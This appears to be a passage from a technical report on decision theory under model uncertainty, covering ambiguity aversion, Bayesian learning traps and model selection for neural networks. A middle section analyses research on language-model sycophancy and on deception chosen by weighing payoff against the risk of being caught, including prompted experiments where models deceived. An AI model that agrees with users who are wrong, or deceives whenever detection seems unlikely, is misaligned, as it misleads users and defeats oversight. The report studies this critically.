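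Now suppose someone will announce whether the ball is yellow before the chooser has to decide. If it is yellow, both bets win. If it is not, the chance of red is between 1/3 and 1 and the chance of black is between 0 and 2/3, depending on how many balls are black. The maxmin choice is then red, contrary to the plan. Someone who foresees this knows that if they hear the announcement, they will in effect end up with the bet on "red or yellow", so they would pay up to $33.33 not to hear it.

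This is a serious objection, because a person who maximises expected utility never expects free information to do harm. One reply is that the chooser should commit to the plan in advance. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues assume such commitment in their investment example and set aside the problem of changing plans. Commitment works for a machine with a programmed controller, but it is less convincing for a person who can reconsider, since they would have to choose black when their own rule favours red.

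Another reply is to change the set of distributions. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed in 2003 that maxmin choosers stick to their plans if the set is *rectangular*, meaning that it contains every combination of a possible probability for the announcement and a possible set of probabilities after it. In the urn, the probability of yellow can be anything from 0 to 2/3, and the probability of red if the ball isn't yellow can be anything from 1/3 to 1. Combining them freely produces distributions in which red has a probability of 1/9 or of 1, although the chooser knows it is 1/3. With this larger set, "black or yellow" is worth $0 in the worst case, so the chooser prefers "red or yellow" from the start. This removes the inconsistency, but maxmin then no longer explains the preference for "black or yellow" that it was supposed to explain. The right set also depends on what the chooser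 will learn and when.

The problem also arises in the multiplier approach. *Robust hidden Markov LQG problems* (Hansen, Mayer and Sargent, 2010) studies four versions of a game against an opponent who picks the worst distribution, in which part of the state is hidden. The worst-case beliefs about the hidden state are inconsistent over time in three of the versions, while the fourth imposes consistency.

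This is a strong reason to prefer averaging for someone who will keep learning and deciding, but it doesn't affect an owner who makes only one decision and learns nothing more before making it.

### Which models count?

Suppose the owner adds a third model, C, in which each run fails with probability 1/2. Under C, the probability of ten successes is 1/1,024. If the three models have equal prior probabilities, C's posterior probability is about 0.001, and adding it lowers the limit on L only from 59 to 57 under averaging. Although the data have almost ruled out C, adding it lowers the limit from 11 to 1 under maxmin and from 20 to 3 under minimax regret.

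The same difficulty arises within model B. The limit of 11 comes from treating B as one model whose forecast averages over its failure rates. If the owner instead treats every failure rate between 0 and 1 as a separate model, the worst one has a failure rate of 1, and the owner leaves the machine off for any positive L. The decision here therefore depends on where the owner draws the line between a model and a parameter, which is partly a matter of convenience.

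The axioms for maxmin don't help the owner choose the set. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem, the set C is derived from the person's preferences, so someone who doesn't yet know what to prefer can't use them to find it. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues take the set Q as given, such as a policy maker's collection of climate models, and their rule is just as vulnerable to the addition of a bad model.

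An owner can remove models that fit the data poorly, for example by keeping only the failure rates that gave ten successes at least 5% of the probability that the best-fitting rate gave them. The highest remaining rate is 0.26, which gives a maxmin limit of 2.9. After a thousand successes, the limit would be about 333. This rule responds to evidence, but the 5% cut-off is as hard to justify as a prior.

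Van Oosten and Wang (2026), in *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics*, instead build the set from the posterior. They distort the models' probabilities by an amount that reflects the person's aversion to ambiguity, and the set contains every averaged forecast the distortion allows. Suppose the distortion can at most double the owner's probability for any model or group of models. Model B's probability can then be as high as 0.183, and the failure probability lies between 0.010 and 0.023. The worst case gives a limit of about 42, which adding model C would lower only to about 40. Under suitable conditions, the set shrinks as the posterior concentrates on one model, so decisions become less cautious as evidence accumulates.

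Smooth ambiguity also weights models by their probability, but with an exponential φ an improbable model can still reverse the decision. At L = 50, running the machine under C is worth −24.5, which is bad enough that C, with a probability of only 0.001, turns a narrow acceptance at α = 0.2 into a clear refusal. Improbable models can also change the decision under averaging if the losses are large enough, but averaging never inflates their influence as the exponential φ does.

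### Does averaging hide disagreement?

Critics of averaging object that it treats two different situations alike. Under averaging, an owner who knows that the failure probability is exactly 0.0167 runs the machine up to L = 59, and so does an owner who is unsure whether it is 0.01 or 0.083. Van Oosten and Wang call this behaviour ambiguity-neutral, because the person perceives ambiguity but decides as if there were only one model.

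The charge is correct for a single run with fixed utilities. The defender replies that nothing else about the next run affects the owner's gains and losses, so there is nothing more to consider.

The disagreement reappears when the problem involves more than one run. If the next run fails, the torn owner's probability of failure rises from 0.017 to 0.076 and the limit drops to 12, while the other owner's limit stays at 59. The difference is also large if the owner has a hundred copies that share one failure rate and runs each once. If the rate is known to be 0.0167, the chance of ten or more failures is below 1 in 100,000. Under the averaged models it is about 3%, because B might be true, which would make all the copies unreliable. An owner who could not survive ten failures can include this in the utility function, and averaging will then lead to a refusal without any special aversion to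 ambiguity.

Averaging the wrong quantity, however, does hide disagreement between models. Banks use a measure called *expected shortfall*, the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. At L = 50, the machine's average loss in the worst 5% of cases is 9.2 under A and 50 under B. The average of these two figures, weighted by the models' probabilities, is 12.9, but the expected shortfall of the averaged forecast is 16.0. Van Oosten and Wang show that averaging each model's expected shortfall can make an action look safer as beliefs about the models become more spread out. Expected utility has no such gap, because averaging the models' expected utilities gives the same answer as calculating expected utility from the averaged forecast.

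The defence therefore works as long as the owner keeps the separate models and their probabilities instead of reducing them to the number 0.0167. It does not help someone who has no basis for the probabilities. An average would then be more precise than the owner's knowledge justifies, and reporting the range of limits would be more honest.

### How much caution?

One way to set α is to consider a simpler bet than the machine. Suppose the owner thinks the unknown urn is equally likely to be all red or all black, and the prize is worth as much as a successful run. With α = 0.2, a bet on the urn is worth the same as a known 47.5% chance of the prize, and with α = 0.3, a known 46.3% chance. So at L = 50, the owner's decision changes at the α of someone who would give up between two and three percentage points of their chance of winning to know that the odds were even.

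This method assumes that the same attitude applies to a small prize and a loss of 50, and that this attitude is separate from the person's beliefs. Epstein argued in 2010 that some Ellsberg-style thought experiments cause trouble for the smooth model. The model's originators reply in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model* that the experiments pose no difficulty for separating ambiguity attitudes from beliefs or for calibrating those attitudes.

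For λ, Hansen and colleagues use *detection error probabilities*. The idea is to fear only those distributions that the available data could not easily tell apart from the model. Suppose someone sees some runs of the machine and has to guess whether they came from model A or from the worst distribution at L = 50, each being equally likely. The best guesser is still wrong this often:

| Fear of misspecification | Feared failure probability | Errors after 10 runs | Errors after 100 runs |
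|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 50 | 0.027 | 43% | 25% |
| λ = 20 | 0.115 | 20% | 0.6% |

After ten runs, the distribution that an owner guards against at λ = 20 is still plausible, but if it were the true one, a hundred runs would almost certainly have revealed it. The owner should therefore raise λ as data accumulate.

The choice of λ should also depend on the stakes. At λ = 50, doubling both the gain and the loss raises the feared failure probability from 0.027 to 0.072, although the evidence about the machine has not changed. An owner who wants to guard against the same distributions in both cases has to double λ as well.

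Detection errors cannot settle how much error to tolerate. But they turn a question about λ, for which nobody has intuitions, into one an engineer can help answer, about how different the machine could be from the model without anyone having noticed. The calculation still assumes that runs fail independently, so it would not show how long clustered failures could go unnoticed.

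## What happens when an agent's own actions produce the data it learns from?

At L = 60, one more run of the machine has an expected value of −0.019 under the averaged models, so an owner with a single decision to make leaves it off. But the owner learns something from a run and nothing from leaving the machine off. After an eleventh success, the probability of failure on the next run drops from 0.0167 to 0.0157, and that run is worth +0.042. An owner who can run the machine twice should count both runs:

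−0.019 + 0.983 × 0.042 ≈ +0.023

Here 0.983 is the probability that the first run succeeds. If it fails, the owner stops and the second run adds nothing. So a planner with two runs ahead starts the machine, while a planner with one run refuses, even though both have the same beliefs and utilities.

### Planning over beliefs

This calculation is a small *Bayes-adaptive* decision problem, which treats the agent's beliefs as part of its situation. Each action brings an immediate payoff and may also change the agent's beliefs. With n decisions left and current belief b, the best achievable value is

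Vₙ(b) = max over actions a of { E_b[u(a, y)] + E_b[Vₙ₋₁(b′)] }

where y is the outcome, b′ is the belief after updating on it, and V₀ is zero. The planner works backwards from the last decision. No separate bonus for curiosity is necessary, because information already counts through the better decisions it makes possible later.

With ten runs ahead, starting the machine at L = 60 is worth +1.41. The largest acceptable loss rises from 59 for one run to about 61 for two and 71 for ten.

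The machine is an easy case because its history reduces to two counts, successes and failures. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) describes exact planning as intractable in general, because the space of possible beliefs grows with the complexity of the models. One exception is a choice among independent options with discounted rewards, which can be solved exactly by giving each option a score called the Gittins index.

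### How a false belief survives

Suppose the owner decides every morning at L = 60 and looks only one run ahead. The owner refuses, observes nothing, and has the same beliefs the next morning, so refuses again. If model A is true, the owner never learns that each run would have been worth +0.39.

Planning ahead makes this less likely but does not rule it out. At L = 75 even the ten-run planner refuses, although each run would be worth +0.24 if A were true. Refusing is rational given the owner's beliefs, because the expected loss from finding out whether A is true is greater than the expected gain.

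An agent can also act every day and still learn nothing about what would happen if it acted differently. In *Unintended Consequences*, Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) imagine a tribe that performs a ritual before every dawn because it believes the sun would otherwise not rise. The tribe never skips a day, so every sunrise agrees with its theory. In their other example, by contrast, a governor's policy produces evidence against itself, because a bounty on dead cobras leads people to breed cobras.

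The tribe gets stuck with a false theory of causes, but an agent can also get stuck when its model contains the truth. In *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026) study an agent who chooses x, observes y = α + βx + noise, and learns α and β by Bayes' rule. In one example, a firm chooses an amount of advertising x, and its payoff is sales y minus a cost of x²/2. If the firm believes that β equals b and considers only the current period, it chooses x = b.

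Suppose α and β are both 10. The best choice is x = 10, which gives an average payoff of 60. A firm that believes α is 34 and β is 6 chooses x = 6 and expects sales of 34 + 36 = 70. True average sales are 10 + 60, also 70. Because its forecasts are right on average, the firm has no reason to change, and it earns an average of 52 instead of 60.

Small changes in x could expose the error, but they shrink toward zero. Each observation adds information about β roughly in proportion to the squared distance between the current x and the average of past choices. As beliefs settle, x settles too, so this distance shrinks, and its square shrinks faster. For example, if the distance fell like 1/t, the total information from infinitely many periods would be finite.

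Kaji and colleagues prove that complete learning has probability zero under two main conditions. The agent's action must be a smooth function of its beliefs, and the action must change when the estimated slope changes, even if the current forecast stays the same. They point out that the result covers automated systems, including AI agents, that maximise a per-period objective.

In the companion paper, *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026), the agent values information and plans optimally but discounts the future. For every discount factor below one, it can still remain near a wrong belief with probability close to one if it starts near that belief and is confident enough. A small experiment close to the action that currently looks best reduces the payoff only slightly but also yields little information, and the agent eventually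 finds that the information isn't worth the loss. The result applies to a single agent in a stable linear environment with normal noise. Outside data or compulsory experiments could change it.

### Thompson sampling

William Thompson proposed a much cheaper way to explore in 1933. At every step, *Thompson sampling*

1. draws one model, with its parameter values, at random from the posterior;
2. takes the action that would be best if that model were true;
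3. observes the outcome;
4. updates the posterior and starts again.

At L = 60, the owner draws model A with probability 0.909, and in that case runs the machine. If the draw is model B, the owner also draws a failure rate and runs the machine only if that rate is below 1/61. Overall, the owner runs the machine with probability 0.92. Unlike the one-run planner, an agent following this rule does not get stuck, because it keeps trying any action that could still be the best.

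Researchers usually judge such rules by their regret against the truly best action a*, added up over T steps:

Regret_T = Σ [ r(a*) − r(aₜ) ]

Here r(a) is the true average reward of action a. Dai and colleagues report that when the true process is among the models, Thompson sampling's regret grows only logarithmically with T, which in many settings is close to the best possible rate. Regret that grows like ln T only doubles between a thousand steps and a million, so the average regret per step goes to zero.

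That guarantee requires the prior to give the truth some weight and each action's rewards to keep the same distribution over time. It is also a result about *bandit* problems, named after slot machines, in which a bad choice lowers the reward once and leaves the later choices intact. Low average regret over a million steps would not make up for a failure that destroyed the machine or injured someone.

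Thompson sampling chooses each action with the probability that the action is best. Unlike exact planning, it ignores the number of decisions left and the size of the losses. With one run left at L = 60, it still starts the machine 92% of the time, even though running has an expected loss. It does so equally often at L = 98, where running gains 0.01 if A is true and loses 7.25 on average if B is true. After a failure on the eleventh run at L = 60, the ten-run planner stops, but Thompson sampling runs the machine again with probability 0.55, at an expected loss of 3.6.

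The theorem about discounting planners therefore doesn't contradict Thompson sampling's guarantee. Kaji and colleagues distinguish between eventually choosing the best action and correctly valuing the rewards received along the way. An infinitely patient agent can learn completely without lowering its long-run average reward. In their setting, a discounting agent that learns the truth has given up more reward than the knowledge was worth.

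### When every model is wrong

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes posterior sampling, another name for Thompson sampling, as the well-specified counterpart of the misspecified learners that economists study. For those learners, the KL-closest model is no longer a fixed target, because the data depend on what the agent does. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define where such learning can come to rest. For a single agent, an action is a *Berk-Nash equilibrium* if there is a belief such that

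- the belief gives weight only to the models that are KL-closest to the outcomes this action really produces;
- the action has the highest expected utility under that belief.

Berk-Nash equilibrium is named after Berk's theorem on false models and John Nash's equilibrium for games. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if behaviour converges, it converges to such an equilibrium. The definition does not depend on how well the agent would do with a better model.

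*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to agree with users who are wrong. The agent can agree with a mistaken user or correct the mistake, and each reply earns a reward of 1 or 0. The agent assumes that agreeing earns a 1 with probability θ and that correcting earns a 1 with probability 1 − θ. No value of θ is correct when the two true probabilities do not add up to 1, for example when both replies usually earn a 1 or both usually earn a 0.

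If a share s of its replies agree, the best-fitting value is

θ* = s × p_agree + (1 − s) × (1 − p_correct)

where p_agree and p_correct are the true reward probabilities. The agent agrees when θ* is above 1/2. Two cases show what can happen:

| True reward for agreeing / correcting | θ* if it always agrees | It then prefers | θ* if it always corrects | It then prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 / 0.8 | 0.6 | agreeing | 0.2 | correcting |
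| 0.2 / 0.4 | 0.2 | correcting | 0.6 | agreeing |

In the first case, an agent that always agrees finds that agreeing works 60% of the time and infers that correcting would work 40% of the time. Correcting would actually work 80% of the time, but the agent never tries it. Both replies are equilibria, so the agent's early history determines which one it ends up with.

In the second case, neither reply is an equilibrium. When agreeing goes badly, the agent infers that correcting works 80% of the time. It switches, finds that correcting works only 40% of the time, and concludes that agreeing is better. If it weighs its whole history equally, it ends up agreeing about a quarter of the time and never stops switching. An agent that kept a separate estimate for each reply and tried both enough times would settle on correcting in both cases.

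To cover cycles, Xu and colleagues use *Berk-Nash rationalizability*, a later concept from Esponda and Pouzo. An action is rationalizable if it belongs to a set in which each action is best under some belief that fits the data from some mixture of the set's actions. In the sycophancy model, correcting is the only rationalizable reply when p_correct > 1/2 > p_agree, but a higher payoff from correcting than from agreeing is not enough to ensure this.

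### Deception and the risk of being caught

In the second model, the agent's reward is 10 for honesty, 100 for undetected deception, and −100 for getting caught. Deception has the higher expected reward if the probability of getting caught is below (100 − 10)/(100 + 100) = 0.45. The true probability is higher, but the agent can only believe values within a fixed interval.

If the interval runs from 0 to 0.1, the agent deceives forever. However often it gets caught, its best-fitting belief is 0.1, which makes deception seem worth 80. If the interval runs from 0.9 to 1, the agent is always honest, even if nobody ever checks. If the interval runs from 0.1 to 0.6, honesty is an equilibrium and deception is not, but deception remains rationalizable because an honest agent gets no evidence about the risk.

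Rationalizability is too permissive in this last case. A Bayesian agent that remembered every outcome could not keep deceiving forever, because repeated deception would teach it that the risk is above 0.45, and later honesty would not erase what it had learned. The theorem linking rationalizability to learning proves only that long-run actions must be rationalizable, not that every rationalizable action can last.

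### What the experiments tested

Xu and colleagues tested these predictions on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. They count these as six model families, though two are Qwen models and two are GPT models. The models came out between July 2024 and September 2025, so all are more than a year old. Three are small or fast versions of larger systems.

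In the sycophancy experiment, a user stated a falsehood, such as that the earth is flat, and the model chose AGREE or CORRECT. Xu and colleagues prompted the model to maximise a "User Satisfaction Score" and to check the history for what earned rewards. They varied the reward probability of each reply over a ten-by-ten grid and ran ten trials of 50 steps at each point. The model saw only its last ten interactions. Nobody retrained the models, so they could learn only from the prompt.

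The behaviour largely matched the predicted pattern. When the reward was high for correcting and low for agreeing, the median rate of agreement near the end was close to zero for all six models. When the rewards were reversed, the models agreed almost all the time. Results varied widely between trials when both rewards were high, and the models switched most often when both were low.

However, a much simpler rule, which repeats the last reply if it earned a reward and switches otherwise, produces a similar pattern. When both replies have a reward probability of 0.2, this rule switches 80% of the time, and when both have a probability of 0.8, it switches only 20% of the time. The rule involves no belief that agreement and correction trade off against each other. An agent with separate, correct estimates could also get stuck on one reply when both are often rewarded, because it never tries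 the other. The experiment therefore tests the predicted behaviour but not the proposed mechanism.

A sharper test would show a model many results for both replies, but more for one than the other. Suppose agreeing earned a reward in 540 of 900 tries and correcting in 80 of 100. The best-fitting θ is (540 + 20)/1,000 = 0.56, so an agent with the one-parameter model would agree. An agent that compared the two success rates, 60% and 80%, would correct. Asking a model what reward it expects from each reply would also help, since Xu and colleagues measured only the choices.

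The deception experiment used the payoffs above and varied the true risk of getting caught from 0 to 1. Here the researchers set the model's beliefs through the system prompt. The "overconfident" prompt told the model that it estimated the risk at less than 10% and rarely updated this belief, "even after failures". With this prompt, the model deceived nearly every time, even when it was almost certain to get caught. With the "pessimistic" prompt, it hardly ever deceived, even at zero risk. With a third prompt, which limited its estimates to between 0.1 and 0.6, it deceived less as the true risk rose but often did not stop completely above 0.45.

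The first two results show mainly that the models followed instructions. The prompts also changed more than beliefs, because one gave the model the role of a hacker and the other said that safety was its highest priority. The experiment does not show that a language model would acquire such a rigid belief in training, or that such a belief causes actual deception by language models.

Xu and colleagues conclude from these results that developers should engineer an agent's beliefs so that it cannot represent a risk low enough to justify deception. Their model supports the narrower point that raising the true risk won't deter an agent that cannot represent the higher risk. But how pessimistic the agent's beliefs must be depends on the payoffs. If the payoff for successful deception were 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold would rise from 0.45 to 0.9, and an agent built never to estimate the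 risk below 0.5 could then deceive.

### When does learning settle down?

Yaw Nyarko showed in 1991 that a seller with a false model of demand can keep changing prices forever. Several papers from 2026 work out when this happens. In *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, Jin (2026) studies agents for whom many parameter values explain the data equally well. The posterior concentrates on the explanations with the smallest learning coefficient, the quantity that replaces half the number of parameters in the Occam factor for neural networks. These tend to be the explanations that need the fewest exact coincidences. For example, a worker with poor results comes to believe that they lack ability, which requires one coincidence, rather than that bad circumstances exactly cancel their talent, which requires two.

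Jin proves that an agent can keep taking an action indefinitely only if the action is best under a belief in these surviving explanations. In some problems no action meets this condition, and the agent's behaviour cycles. This can happen even when the agent's model contains the truth, but only for true parameter values to which the prior gives probability zero.

Dai and colleagues classify all the possible outcomes of Thompson sampling with two models that recommend different actions. The outcome depends on which model fits better under each action. If one model fits better under both, the agent comes to believe it. If each model fits better under the action it recommends, the agent settles permanently on one of them, and chance determines which. If each model fits worse under the action it recommends, the agent's beliefs fluctuate forever.

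They illustrate this with a firm that has the wrong idea of how strongly customers react to prices. Suppose it considers two models of demand at price p, 12 − p and 8 − p, with normal noise of standard deviation 1. The first recommends a price of 6 and the second a price of 4. The result depends on the true demand:

| True average demand | Demand at price 6 (models predict 6 and 2) | Demand at price 4 (models predict 8 and 4) | Long-run behaviour |
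|---|---|---|---|
| 15 − 2p | 3, closer to the second model | 7, closer to the first model | Alternates, charging each price half the time |
| 7.5 − 0.5p | 4.5, closer to the first model | 5.5, closer to the second model | Settles on one price, each with probability 1/2 from even priors |

In the first market, the average revenue is 28 at the low price and 18 at the high one, so the alternating firm loses 5 per period compared with always charging 4. In the second market, the average revenue is 27 at the high price and 22 at the low one, so a firm that settles on the low price also loses 5 per period. In both cases regret grows in proportion to time, so Thompson sampling's usual guarantee no longer holds.

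Dai and colleagues find conditions under which the beliefs of an agent with more than two models keep fluctuating among all of them. These conditions become harder to meet as the number of models grows, so the researchers expect an agent with many models to end up with one or a few.

Adding models can stop the fluctuation without correcting the error. Suppose the firm still believes that demand falls by 1 for each unit of price, but can now adjust the constant in its formula freely, and charges whatever price currently looks best. In both markets it settles on a price of 5 and the model 10 − p. Predicted and true demand are then both 5, so the firm would not discover the error by checking average sales. Its revenue is 25, while the best price in either market would earn about 28.

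The firm that alternates has the data to discover its mistake, since average sales of 7 at a price of 4 and 3 at a price of 6 show that demand falls by 2 per unit of price. A firm that always charges 5 would have to vary its price on purpose to find this out. In a related result, Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, proves that when players suspect all their models are wrong, more informative feedback leaves fewer self-sustaining patterns of behaviour, while more caution does not reliably do so.

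## Does Bayesian model selection work for neural networks?

The firm in the pricing example considered only two models of demand. A neural network that forecast demand would have thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called *weights*, and a vast number of weight settings would fit the same sales records. A network passes its inputs through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function. Training usually means *gradient descent*, which changes the weights in many small steps that reduce the *loss*. For a network that outputs probabilities, the loss is usually the average negative log score on the training data.

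In this report's terms, an architecture (the number, size and type of layers) together with a prior over its weights is a model, and the weights are its parameters. Bayesian model selection would compare architectures by their marginal likelihoods. A *Bayesian neural network* averages its predictions over a posterior for the weights. Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023) note in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* that this often takes a lot of computation and needs better approximations.

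### Why networks strain the theory

A large network can easily fit its training data. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) cites a proof that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can match any labels on n examples with d inputs each. For 1,000 examples with ten inputs each, 2,010 weights are enough. Large networks even reach zero training error on random labels, so a perfect fit is no evidence that a network has found a real pattern.

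Many settings of the weights also compute exactly the same function. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the output, so a layer with 20 units has 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, equivalent arrangements. Many networks use units that output max(0, x), and doubling the weights into such a unit while halving the weights out of it also leaves the output unchanged. The best-fitting settings therefore form long ridges, whereas the Laplace approximation and BIC assume a single bell-shaped peak.

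Choosing a prior is also difficult because hardly anyone has beliefs about an individual weight. Researchers usually give every weight an independent normal prior centred on zero. Sheinkman and Wade, for example, narrow the priors in wider layers partly to keep the calculations from diverging. A poor prior on one parameter may make the marginal likelihood wrong by a modest factor, and these factors multiply when a million weights have poor priors.

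### Choosing a network by its marginal likelihood

In the early 1990s, David MacKay used marginal likelihoods, computed with the Laplace approximation, to choose network architectures and set the width of the prior. The marginal likelihood correlated only weakly with performance on new data when all the weights shared one prior width, and more strongly when each layer had its own. He took a weak correlation as a sign that the models needed improvement.

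The Laplace approximation needs a curvature matrix with a row and a column for every weight, so a network with a million weights needs a matrix with a trillion entries. In 2021, Alexander Immer and colleagues revived MacKay's approach for much larger networks by using approximations to this matrix that take less computation. In *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022), Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues argue that the method measures the wrong thing. The marginal likelihood is the probability of the training data under the prior, but people choosing a network want to know how well it will predict after training.

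In the machine example, after about 100 to 644 successes in a row, model B forecasts the next success better than model A but still has the lower marginal likelihood.

Lotfi and colleagues found the same pattern with curves built from sine and cosine waves. They generated 100 noisy points from a curve with nine frequencies and compared a model that allowed all nine with one that allowed only three. The log marginal likelihood was 53.8 for the smaller model and 28.9 for the larger one, which gives odds of about 65 billion to one in favour of the smaller model, even though it could not represent the true curve. The larger model predicted better from about 50 points onwards, but the marginal likelihood favoured the smaller one until there were 297.

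The prior explains much of this result. The true coefficients shrank quickly at higher frequencies, but the larger model's prior gave them all a standard deviation of 1, which was 81 times too wide at the ninth frequency. When Lotfi and colleagues gave the larger model a prior that shrank at the right rate, it did well on both small and large datasets, and the marginal likelihood favoured it. The example therefore also supports using better priors, but nobody knows how to write down the right prior for a neural network, so the warning still applies to networks.

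They then compared 25 image-recognition networks of various depths and widths on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs. With a narrow prior (a precision, or inverse variance, of 100), networks with higher approximate marginal likelihoods tended to be more accurate. As the precision fell to 0.1 and then 0.001, the correlation between marginal likelihood and accuracy became increasingly negative, although the networks' accuracy hardly changed. The widest prior is 316 times as wide as the narrowest, which lowers the log marginal likelihood by about 5.8 nats for every weight that the data determine, so it falls most for larger networks.

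When the researchers chose a separate prior width for each layer by maximising the marginal likelihood, the correlation became positive, much as MacKay had found. When they tuned a single width for the whole network, the correlation was positive for only one of the two families of architectures.

Some of the trouble comes from the Laplace approximation, which covers only one peak of the posterior. Lotfi and colleagues illustrate this with a model whose predictions depend on sin(w), where w has a uniform prior between −α and α. Widening the range adds peaks that fit equally well, so the true marginal likelihood stays roughly constant. The Laplace estimate still includes only one peak, so it halves when the range doubles.

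They also argue that the marginal likelihood ignores the benefit of averaging over different solutions. Their argument uses the identity

ln P(D | M) = E_posterior[ ln P(D | w) ] − KL(posterior ‖ prior)

where w stands for the weights. The first term on the right scores individual draws from the posterior, so it gives no credit for draws that correct each other's mistakes. The identity is right, but the same quantity is also the total log score of the model's averaged forecasts, made one step ahead. The marginal likelihood therefore does reward averaging while the data come in, though not specifically at the end, when the trained network goes into use.

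### The conditional marginal likelihood

The remedy that Lotfi and colleagues propose is to drop the early forecasts. The *conditional* log marginal likelihood starts the sum at observation m:

Σ ln P(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, M), for i from m to n

In the curve-fitting example, with m = 85, it favoured the larger model. On the photographs, it correlated positively with accuracy for both wide and narrow priors. The largest networks of one family were exceptions because they were accurate but overconfident. Correcting their confidence improved the correlation.

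Kirsch (2023), in *Bayesian Model Selection*, replied that Occam's razor does not determine which of these quantities to use once there is more than one data point. A companion blog post, ICLR Blogposts' *On Bayesian Model Selection*, points out that the conditional marginal likelihood is close to cross-validation. It also reports that the code for the first version of the experiments on photographs computed the ordinary loss on held-out data by mistake. After the correction, the held-out loss of the averaged network still tracked accuracy better than the conditional marginal likelihood did.

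Lotfi and colleagues answered that the bug affected one panel of one figure and that the corrected results led to the same conclusion. They added that most of their experiments used exact calculations, and they reported that held-out loss did worse than their measure. According to ICLR Blogposts, that comparison used the loss of a single network without averaging. Both sides agree that the full marginal likelihood can predict performance on new data poorly. A held-out data set seems simpler and at least as good for choosing among a few trained networks.

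Held-out data are less convenient for tuning thousands of settings at once. In *deep kernel learning*, a network transforms the inputs for a simpler statistical model, and all the network's weights count as settings of that model's prior. Lotfi and colleagues found that when training data were scarce, tuning these weights by the conditional marginal likelihood gave better predictions than tuning them by the full marginal likelihood. The gap closed as the amount of data increased. Neither criterion prevents overfitting, since a flexible enough prior can concentrate on a solution that memorises the data.

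None of the criteria is reliable in every case. ICLR Blogposts describe a linear regression with 64 predictors and three choices of prior and noise level. The full marginal likelihood did not identify the choice that predicted best, and the conditional version, computed on the second half of the data, identified it only after 400 of the 500 observations had been included.

The older approach remains in use. *laplax* (2025), a software package, describes the marginal likelihood as an important tool for choosing a network's settings. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) treats the approximation behind the marginal likelihood as a practical local estimate around one trained solution, not as a description of all plausible weights.

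### Singular learning theory

A neural network still has a well-defined marginal likelihood, even though BIC's parameter count is the wrong penalty. *Singular learning theory*, developed by Sumio Watanabe, gives the correct penalty for large samples.

A network with two weights shows why the penalty changes. Suppose it predicts an outcome as a × b × x, and x has no effect. Every setting with a = 0 or b = 0 is then exactly right, so the best settings form two crossing lines, whereas an ordinary two-parameter model would have a single best point. The network's error is proportional to a²b². If it equals a²b², and a and b range from −1 to 1, then 5.6% of settings have an error of at most 0.0001. If the error were a² + b², which has one best point, only 0.008% would.

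In general, the prior probability of the settings whose KL divergence from the truth is at most ε shrinks roughly like

ε^λ × (ln 1/ε)^(m − 1)

as ε approaches zero. The exponent λ is the *learning coefficient*, and m, a whole number, is its multiplicity. An ordinary model with d parameters has λ = d/2 and m = 1, while the cross has λ = 1/2 and m = 2. A smaller λ means that good settings are more plentiful.

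The *free energy* is the negative log marginal likelihood. Watanabe proved that, for large n,

free energy ≈ n × loss + λ ln n

apart from smaller terms, where the loss is that of the best setting. So λ takes the place of half the parameter count. As Levine explains, λ also determines how well the posterior average predicts. If the model contains the truth, the expected KL divergence of its next forecast is about λ/n. With a million examples, an ordinary model with a million parameters would lose about 0.5 nats per forecast by this formula. A network of the same size with λ = 1,000 would lose about 0.001.

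The formula also applies to the neighbourhood of a single solution, which has its own *local* learning coefficient. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, use it to compare two solutions of the same network. Suppose the more complex solution has a loss lower by 0.001 nats per example and a λ higher by 5. The posterior prefers it when

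0.001 × n > 5 × ln n

which, in samples of realistic size, means beyond about 54,500 examples. With 10,000 examples, the better fit is worth 10 nats and the penalty is 46, so the simpler solution wins overwhelmingly. With 100,000, the fit is worth 100 nats and the penalty is 58. The change is abrupt: the odds go from 100 to 1 for the simpler solution at about 49,400 examples to 100 to 1 against it at about 59,600.

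Calculating λ exactly requires algebraic geometry and is feasible only for small models. For larger networks, researchers estimate it by sampling. They temper the posterior with a learning rate of 1/ln n, draw weights from it near the trained solution, and measure how far the average total loss exceeds the minimum. The excess is about λ ln n.

### Does gradient descent follow the same preference?

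Watanabe's theorem describes a Bayesian posterior, but gradient descent starts from one random setting of the weights and moves through nearby settings. It could stop at a solution with a high free energy because that solution was nearby. Levine calls the connection between gradient descent and the Bayesian posterior a central open question.

One reason to expect a connection is that training is noisy, because each step uses only a small batch of the data. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) studies an idealised version in which random noise keeps moving the weights after the loss has reached zero. For example, the loss x⁴y² is zero wherever x = 0 or y = 0. Its learning coefficient is 1/4 along the line x = 0 and 1/2 along the rest of the line y = 0. Larsson's calculation suggests that weights starting on the line y = 0 drift towards x = 0, with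 a pull that grows as they approach, and then stay on the line x = 0, where the coefficient is smaller.

Larsson assumes noise of equal strength in every direction and a smooth (analytic) loss, which excludes networks with max(0, x) units. He also does not fully prove that the process converges to the behaviour he derives. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) model late training as diffusion through a porous material. They find that, for reasonable training settings, the weights settle into something like a tempered posterior, restricted to the regions that training can reach. The solution with the lowest free energy may lie outside those regions.

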